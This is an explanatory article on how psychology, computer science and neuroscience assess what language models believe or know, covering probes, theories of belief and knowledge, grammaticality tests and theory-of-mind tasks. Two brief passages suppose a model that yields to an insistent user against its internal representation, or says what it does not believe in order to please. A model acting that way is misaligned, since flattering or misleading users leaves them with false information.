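# How psychology, computer science and neuroscience establish what a learned system believes or knows

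## What it means to say that a learned system believes or knows something

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than from rules that a person wrote. The best-known examples are language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but other learned systems play board games or recognise images. People routinely say that a chatbot "knows" French or "thinks" that a film came out in 1994. An engineer can check what a database contains by looking up an entry, but a learned system has no such entries, so researchers infer what it has learned from other evidence, using methods from psychology, computer science and neuroscience. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they mean by "believe" and "know", which philosophers have long disagreed about.

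Suppose a language model answers "Canberra" when someone asks it for the capital of Australia. Many people get this question wrong because Sydney is bigger and more famous. Does the model believe that Canberra is the capital, and does it know this?

### What training leaves behind

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. These weights are the network's parameters, and large models have billions of them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets them. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stretch of text. An algorithm measures how poorly those probabilities predicted the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to improve the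 prediction. Developers repeat this on up to trillions of words. To make a chatbot, they then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case sample conversations and answers that people have ranked. Training leaves only the parameters, and nobody can find the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" written in them.

When a user types the question, the software splits it into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates those lists using information from the other tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 for "Canberra" and 0.03 for "Sydney". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed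 after training.

A researcher can do three things with such a system. The simplest is to observe its outputs, for example by asking for Australia's capital in twenty wordings and counting the answers. A researcher can also read the activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. If a probe can predict from the activations which country a question is about, the country is decodable, but this does not show that the network uses that information. To test for use, researchers intervene, meaning they change activations or parameters and observe the effect on the output. One common intervention is patching. A researcher runs the model on the same question about France, saves an activation from one layer, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during the run about Australia. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation helped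 determine which country the answer was about.

Some critics would stop here, arguing that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the network, but knowing the objective is not enough to determine what the network learned to do.

### Four claims about one answer

Someone who says a model "has" the fact about Canberra may be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

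The most modest claim is that the system contains the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, by which a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given that state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Canberra is the capital of Australia whatever state the model is in, so the definition implies that every state of everything carries that information. A sensible test therefore uses many cases. A probe has to separate true pairings of country and capital from false ones, including pairings that were not in the probe's training data. This is still a low bar, because an atlas also contains the information.

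To represent that Canberra is the capital, a system needs an internal state that stands for the fact. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry the information, and the system must use that information in what it does next. They add that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. In their example, flies, and occasionally bees, set off a nerve signal in a frog. If the signal means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and the frog never makes a mistake. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, one has to say what the signal is for. Philosophers usually answer by appealing to a history of selection, through evolution for the frog or training for the network.

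Researchers can test whether a model misrepresents a fact. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", and a probe classifies the relevant activation pattern as the one for Sydney. If researchers change only that pattern, to the one for Canberra, and the answer becomes "Canberra", they have fair evidence that the model misrepresented the capital rather than just misreading the question. Millière and Buckner set out this procedure for grammatical number (singular or plural). It would be harder to apply to capitals, because a single fact is difficult to isolate from related facts.

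Believing a proposition involves more than representing it. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. A model may well represent the proposition that Sydney is the capital of Australia when it is writing wrong options for a geography quiz or playing an ill-informed tourist, but it need not regard the proposition as true in either case.

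Knowledge requires a belief to be true. A model could firmly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it could not know this, because it is false. Most philosophers would add that the belief must not be true merely by luck.

Whether the four claims form a ladder, with information at the bottom and knowledge at the top, depends on what belief is, because on some accounts a system can believe things without representing them internally.

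### Three accounts of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) estimates that most philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism. On this view, to believe that Canberra is the capital is to have an internal representation with that content that is ready for use in inference and guides plans. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, required that such states be true or false, that they cause things, and that the everyday generalisations about belief and desire largely hold of them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies these three conditions to machines.

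Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents already meet these conditions. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores observations and goals as text. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's stored description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident. The stored sentences are true or false, and they cause behaviour. The argument works for stored text, but we learn much less from it about a bare model that produces "Canberra" from its parameters, where nobody has written the belief down in English. A representationalist has to look for the belief in such a model with probes and interventions, and needs criteria for recognising it. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics and actual use by the model.

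Dispositionalists think inner structure matters only because of the behaviour it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. Older versions of the view reduced belief to outward behaviour, but a belief doesn't always show in behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had strong reason to hide it.

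*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* gives the most developed current version, comparing a belief to a personality trait. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, and nothing deeper in the brain has to be present. Because Schwitzgebel includes feelings, a system without consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. He therefore defines a substitute for such systems, "belief*", which leaves out experience. A model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital if it consistently gives that answer when asked and frequently mentions the fact when it is relevant, for instance when a user wants to visit the federal parliament. It must also rarely deny the fact or profess ignorance of it, and commonly draw the obvious consequences. This pattern must stay fairly stable until the model receives new evidence.

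In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, but by the end of the same reply it had settled on cobalt, which is correct. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time did not generally meet the conditions, but came close enough for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced the ones Schwitzgebel tested, so the manganese case is now more useful as an example of failure to meet the conditions. Schwitzgebel sees an advantage of the dispositional account in its ability to explain in-between cases, in which someone half believes something. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that this attempt to improve on older versions of the account fails.

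Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask what an observer needs to make sense of it. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can calculate from physical law, assume that it will work as designed, or take what he called the intentional stance, which means crediting it with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. Someone who assumes that a chatbot takes Canberra to be Australia's capital and aims to be helpful will predict its travel advice quite well, whereas nobody could do so by working through billions of multiplications by hand. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour follows such a pattern has the belief, and there is no further fact to discover. Donald Davidson reached a similar position by imagining an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language and has to work out meanings and beliefs together.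 Both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

On this account, one can test whether a system has beliefs by checking how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test. Early models were too incoherent for talk of belief to be of much use, but highly capable models were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well. The paper also concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist who follows Dennett could not easily do so, since the view requires only successful prediction.

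Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious challenge to the claim that language models have beliefs is instability, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a very different answer. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. The second reply needs evidence from inside the network, because otherwise a defender could explain away any contradiction as a lie.

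The accounts give different answers in two kinds of case. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table of all possible exchanges. It would say "Canberra" at every appropriate moment, so anyone who judges by behaviour alone has trouble denying that it believes Canberra is Australia's capital, while a representationalist can object that it contains only a table. (Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally such machines, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited.) The second kind of case is a model that gives in to an insistent user and agrees that the capital is Sydney, while a probe still decodes Canberra from its activations. If that inner state keeps playing its usual role, a representationalist can say that the model still believes the capital is Canberra,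 despite its answer. A dispositionalist could accept all the same measurements but is more likely to call it an in-between case.

### Stored and active attitudes

Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, which is a way of relating to a proposition. Other propositional attitudes include wanting a proposition to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument. Credence is degree of belief expressed as a number, so a person with credence 0.25 that it will rain thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who want to understand an AI system should try to identify its propositional attitudes, because finding its concepts is not enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers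 also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since the same proposition might be a goal or a prediction.

Chalmers also separates dispositional from occurrent attitudes. A dispositional belief is one that can be activated, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment, as when somebody is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that a network's parameters would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations occurrent ones. So a model that nobody is using could still have the dispositional belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and asking it about the capital would produce the occurrent judgement.

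The distinction affects what an experiment can show. A probe reads activations, so it provides evidence about a judgement on one occasion. The distinction also bears on an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence. A deployed model's parameters do not change while people talk to it, so by this condition it might seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do respond to evidence. A model given a credible report that Australia has moved its government to Melbourne, for example, may change its answers for the rest of the conversation. On their reading, Helton's condition allows that a language model could have occurrent beliefs, even if what its parameters store is something less than belief.

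Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to work out a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. It descends from a project of the 1970s that Davidson named radical interpretation. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, "Karl", to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. For a neural network, the interpreter can have nearly all the computational facts, which no one has ever had for a human brain. The ambitious version of the project would produce a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log would list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the move. Nothing close to this existed in 2025. Most of the probes that Chalmers reviewed had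 to be trained for one proposition at a time, on cases where the researchers already knew the truth.

Chalmers answers the objection that machines have no minds, and therefore no beliefs, by proposing "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. This lets the research go ahead, but it also means that very simple devices can have such attitudes. Chalmers accepts, for example, that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it.

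### Knowledge and luck

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows that p if p is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions are not enough. In a well-known example of the kind of case he raised, John looks into a field, sees what appears to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep out of sight behind it. John's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would say that he knew. Philosophers have since tried to state the missing condition that rules out luck, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that anyone has succeeded.

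A language model can be correct by luck in at least two ways. It might give "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability, and the software might happen to pick "Canberra". That is a guess, and on most views not even a belief. The second way is closer to John's case. A model might learn its capitals from a tidy-looking table whose entries someone had shuffled at random, with Australia's row coming out right by chance. It would answer "Canberra" confidently and consistently, but it might also answer "Nairobi" for Canada. Questions about Australia alone would never expose the luck, so tests of knowledge have to check neighbouring facts or how the belief arose.

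*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and counts their success as luck. That conclusion does not necessarily follow for language models, because the process that produces an explanation need not be the one that produced the answer. Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false reasons for their own outputs. If a model answers "Canberra" and explains the answer badly, this may only show that it is bad at explaining itself.

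Researchers who work on language models have mostly used "know" loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces a common practice to a 2019 benchmark that counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled in a blank, as in "The capital of Germany is ___". A model can pass with "Berlin" and then give "Hamburg" when the sentence changes slightly. Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a model must meet, and asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each.

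| Definition | What it requires of the model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true proposition and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true proposition, with a rationale or a traceable source | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
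| Intellectual virtue | Confidence in a true proposition that comes only from aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive accuracy | Probable correctness about the proposition and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

These percentages need careful interpretation because fewer than forty of the respondents were computer scientists. The survey also described knowledge as true belief without including the coherence requirement, which may have made that definition look weaker to philosophers than it is.

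Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so the model fails the definition of knowledge as coherent true belief. It
passes the definition as justified true belief, because it could give correct reasons when asked to go step by step. It also passes on predictive accuracy, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Failing the model for incoherence seems harsh, since many zoologists would answer no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" and mean it as a generalisation with exceptions. Taken literally, the coherence condition also requires confidence in every logical consequence of a fact, which no human has.

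In 2024, when language models were weaker than they are today, 54% of the philosophers said that the models did not know anything and 11% said that they did. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Part of this gap may arise because the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

### How each discipline argues

Psychologists infer what a system knows from its behaviour under controlled conditions. They would reword the question about Australia, mention Sydney just beforehand as a distraction, and add comparison questions that a system relying on shallow associations would get wrong. They distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour a particular test brings out. The two can differ because a system may answer correctly by using a surface cue, or incorrectly because of a difficulty in the test unrelated to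 geography.

Computer scientists often begin with a definition and work out what follows from it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal model, a formal description of what affects what, without making claims about minds. A theorem then applies to every system that fits the definition, and only to those. Computer scientists may also control a system's training, so they can check whether Canberra appeared in the data or train a second model without it.

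Neuroscientists look for activity that varies with some feature of the world, then alter it to see whether behaviour changes to match. In an artificial network they can record every activation and repeat an intervention exactly, which they cannot do in a brain. Decoding "Canberra" from one layer would give them a candidate for the model's belief about Australia's capital. The evidence would be much stronger if changing that layer made the model answer "Sydney" and also tell people visiting the federal parliament to go to Sydney.

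## Does a language model know English grammar?

Nearly every adult speaker of English can tell that "I eated an apple" is wrong, though few could state the rules for the past tense. Linguists still say that these speakers know the grammar. This is a weaker kind of knowledge than the philosophers' justified true belief. It requires only that someone has learned the patterns that separate well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones and can apply them to new sentences. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers tested whether language models know English grammar in this sense, and they reached opposite conclusions despite starting with the same 80 sentences.

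### Asking the model

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models directly, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, known as davinci2 and davinci3, and the ChatGPT of February 2023. The test sentences covered eight points of grammar, such as adjective order and subject-verb agreement, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Each model judged each sentence ten times, which made 2,400 answers in all.

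Davinci2 scored 59%, davinci3 56% and ChatGPT 57%, where guessing would have given 50%. About three quarters of all the answers were "yes". This bias explains much of the pattern of errors, since always answering "yes" gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong. Davinci3 came close to that, answering "yes" 89% of the time. None of the models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and all of them sometimes changed their answer when the same sentence came up again.

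Eighty native speakers answered the same question about the same sentences, ten people for each point of grammar. They scored well above chance on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

### Comparing probabilities

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence, rather than asking it any questions, and counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable.

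Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each token in turn yields the probability of the whole sentence. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Sentence | "The keys to the cabinet" | Verb | "on the table" | Total log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet **are** on the table | −18.0 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −22.7 |
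| The keys to the cabinet **is** on the table | −18.0 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −26.0 |

A total closer to zero means a higher probability. The totals differ by 3.3, which with natural logarithms makes the grammatical sentence about 27 times as probable, so the model passes. It would also have passed with a difference of 0.1, because the test only checks which sentence is more probable. The choice of nouns matters because a model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would give "is" a higher probability.

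On this measure the models were perfect or nearly perfect on every point of grammar except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the club hired won was stolen". People also did poorly on those sentences, getting only 47.1% right. Hu and colleagues also compared the surprisal of the two sentences in each pair. Surprisal is the negative log probability, so it is higher for less probable sentences. The higher a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the fewer people accepted it as grammatical, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

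Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical although 43% of the participants accepted it. They noticed that people in the original test had pressed one of two keys, while models had written free answers that the researchers then coded. When Hu and colleagues gave models the exact instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people did. But davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, even though davinci3 ranked almost all the pairs correctly, so better instructions can't explain the whole disagreement.

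In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the two tests were not comparable. Fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one, and the coding of the prompted answers was too generous in places. Their main complaint was that people had judged sentences one at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. They argued that if surprisal reveals grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost exactly what those models had scored when prompted.

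### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' competence in a language from their performance. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the argument that a score may reflect how researchers gave the test to people or machines rather than what either can do.

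Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming a mind. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or panic and fail despite knowing the subject. In the grammar test, a model that matches verbs to the nearest noun would get "The cabinet is open" right without having learned agreement. Conversely, a model trained on text with the word "grammatical" removed could learn just as much about English sentences and still be unable to answer when asked whether one is grammatical.

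Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether prompting a model gives the same results as measuring its probabilities directly. They used six models and four tasks, ranging from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. For each task they measured the relevant probabilities directly and through three kinds of prompt. A direct measurement might give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A prompt would add a question about which word was most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would produce the same probabilities both ways, but these models did not. Direct measurement generally gave equal or better scores, and the less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less the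 two methods agreed. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a similar result from Song and colleagues in 2025, in which models fine-tuned for chat retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in conversation.

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This would explain davinci3's split result, but it also makes the models rather easy to defend. Dentella and colleagues had already warned that if critics may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. The warning is fair, and it can be met by asking for independent evidence that the test, and not a lack of grammar, caused the failure. Millière and Rathkopf require that the test's extra demand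 lower the score and be separate from the ability under test, and they think that explicit questions about grammar meet both conditions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) adds that such questions would confuse many people too.

Ignoring these extra demands is one form of what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, holding models to human standards without a good reason. For example, one study found that people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Psychologists who study children and animals have long had to worry about such unequal comparisons.

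The other form of the bias is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from ours. Millière and Rathkopf argue, for example, that a network can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it has only memorised a huge table of sums. They accept that researchers should also avoid crediting models with human abilities too readily, but complain that researchers look hard for cases where a language model succeeds without competence and seldom consider that a competent model might fail.

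### Can probability measure grammar?

Chomsky raised an older objection to using probabilities at all. In 1957 he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although hardly anybody would say it. A sentence can be improbable because it is long, contains rare words or describes something absurd.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". "Water cold" breaks a rule of word order, "cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but makes no sense. The nonsensical sentences had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models, whereas the ungrammatical ones should have had the highest surprisal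 if low probability were specifically a sign of bad grammar. The strange sentences were about level with the ungrammatical ones in seven models and higher in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare using minimal pairs to detecting salt from a diner's face. If the dishes differ only in saltiness, a look of disgust will track the salt, but in an ordinary restaurant it might have another cause, such as too much oregano.

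Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that probability and grammaticality are different things, and give a theory of how they are related. A writer has a message, *m*, and either expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*m*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*s* | *m*, *g*), summed over all messages *m* and both values of *g*.

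If errors are rare, the log probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly log P(*m*), the log probability of its message. An ungrammatical version with one error has roughly the same message, so its log probability is log P(*m*) + log *ε* + *c*, where *ε* is the chance of making an error and *c* is treated as a constant. Subtracting one from the other removes log P(*m*), so the difference reflects the error, whether the message is ordinary or bizarre.

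Comparing the probabilities a model gives two strings of words tests its grammar only if both strings express the same message. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Likewise, comparing "cold laptops" with "cold water" is a poor test of grammar, because the two phrases express different messages.

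The theory predicts that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap in probability when they are not compared in matched pairs. Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%, even after they adjusted the scores for factors such as length. The same models ranked about 80% of the matched pairs correctly. The lack of a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammar. It isn't evidence that a model has grammar either, because a model without any would also show the overlap, so the argument has to rest on the results from matched pairs.

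Those results show that the models respond to grammatical differences between otherwise identical sentences. But the pairs cannot show whether a model distinguishes bad grammar from other kinds of oddity, so some researchers have looked inside the network. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on ordinary sentences and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On linguists' tests, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected if it was detecting grammar.

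Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to associate grammaticality with low probability. Across 25 models, average accuracy never fell by more than 3.2 percentage points. Some probes trained on grammar also responded to plausibility, so they did not fully separate the two. Probes can therefore decode grammaticality from these models as something partly distinct from probability, but neither study altered the activations to test whether the models use this information when they produce text.

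### What current models do

The models in the original dispute are now obsolete, and newer models soon had less trouble with direct questions. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), Dentella, Günther and Leivada repeated half of the original test with the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4. It scored 80%, compared with 76% for people, and no longer favoured "yes". People were still better on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers slightly less often. Dentella and colleagues still prefer prompting to measuring probabilities, arguing that a probability is a number for researchers to interpret, not linguistic behaviour.

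By 2026, language models could judge minimal pairs about as well as a small panel of people. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. When asked to choose the more natural sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs. Panels of five people agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 93%. When the models rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, agreement fell to between 81% and 90%. Tied ratings may explain part of that drop, but judging sentences one at a time still seems harder than comparing them.

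The models did much worse where people disagreed with the answer key. In 19 of the pairs, at most half the judges chose the sentence that the test's makers considered grammatical. A single human judge picked out 47% of such pairs on average, while the models, choosing between the two sentences, picked out only 9% to 20%. Tang and Qu note that a model that rarely disagrees with a test's makers will look accurate as long as most of the labels are right.

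Whether a model's answer is correct can also depend on whose grammar it is supposed to know. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that critics had used to show that models fail at grammar. The average ratings contradicted the official verdict on six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when it was prompted simply for a judgment, and at 0.89 when it was prompted to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language. When prompted for the view of an expert in generative syntax, the school Chomsky founded, both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 matched the official verdict on five of the seven.

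## Does a language model know what other people believe?

Knowing what other people believe helps to predict what they will do, especially when they are mistaken. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions theory of mind. "Know" has a weak sense here too. A system knows what someone believes if it can use what that person has seen and heard to reliably predict what they will say or do. Most tests of this ability in language models are based on a task that psychologists designed for young children.

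Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. In the best-known version, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box. A child who only reports where the marble is will say "the box", while a child who considers what Sally saw has a reason to say "the basket". Both children would give the same answer if Anne had left the marble alone, so the test has to give Sally a false belief to distinguish them. Keller and Eisenmann say that theory of mind develops between the ages of four and six. Some psychologists doubt that the task tests only theory of mind, since a child also has to follow the story and resist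 saying where the marble really is.

### Forty stories and a transparent bag

Stories like Sally's are common in training text, so a model could complete them from memory. To reduce that risk, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Half followed the pattern of the marble story, and the other half involved a container with the wrong label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam believes is in it. In the first version of the study, from February 2023, OpenAI's davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

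The same month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in two of the stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still put a 95% probability on Sam believing that it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model put a 99% probability on Mark thinking the cat was in the basket. With the transparent bag, the model correctly preferred "popcorn" to complete "She loves eating", but an accidental double space in the story changed its preference to "chocolate".

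Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to report that it can multiply with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests it memorised the answers to the easy questions.

Kosinski then revised the tasks and added true-belief controls, in which a small change to the story leaves the character with a correct belief. For example, Sam might open the bag and look inside, or hear from a cousin what it contains. A model that assumes the character is always wrong will fail these controls. Kosinski also added versions that swapped the contents and the label. To solve one task, a model now had to complete 16 sentences correctly across eight stories, which random choices between two words would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts. Davinci-003 dropped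 to 60% on the reworded stories and to 20% with the controls, so much of its original success probably did not come from tracking beliefs. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds, though researchers usually score children less strictly.

Kosinski also objected that a few failures reveal little about how often a model succeeds, and that a model might fail with transparent containers because it does not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this explanation by adding one missing step at a time to the transparent-container stories. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got only 20% of the original stories right, although it had mostly answered correctly when the character opened the container and looked inside. Adding that anyone could see into the container made no difference. Accuracy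 rose to 40% when the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when she looked and recognised what was inside. Accuracy was 27% in a control version where she recognised what was written on the label instead of what was inside, so the extra words alone cannot explain the improvement.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret this as a gap in what models know about the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. That seems too generous, because GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who sees something knows what it is. That inference requires reasoning about minds, and young children can make it.

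Melanie Sclar and colleagues automated the search for failures in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024). Their program generates stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, and searches for stories that a model gets wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on the hardest ones. These are not average scores, because the program selects for failure. Sclar and colleagues attribute the failures partly to poor state tracking. A model that loses track of what has happened in a story can fail even if it misunderstands nothing about beliefs.

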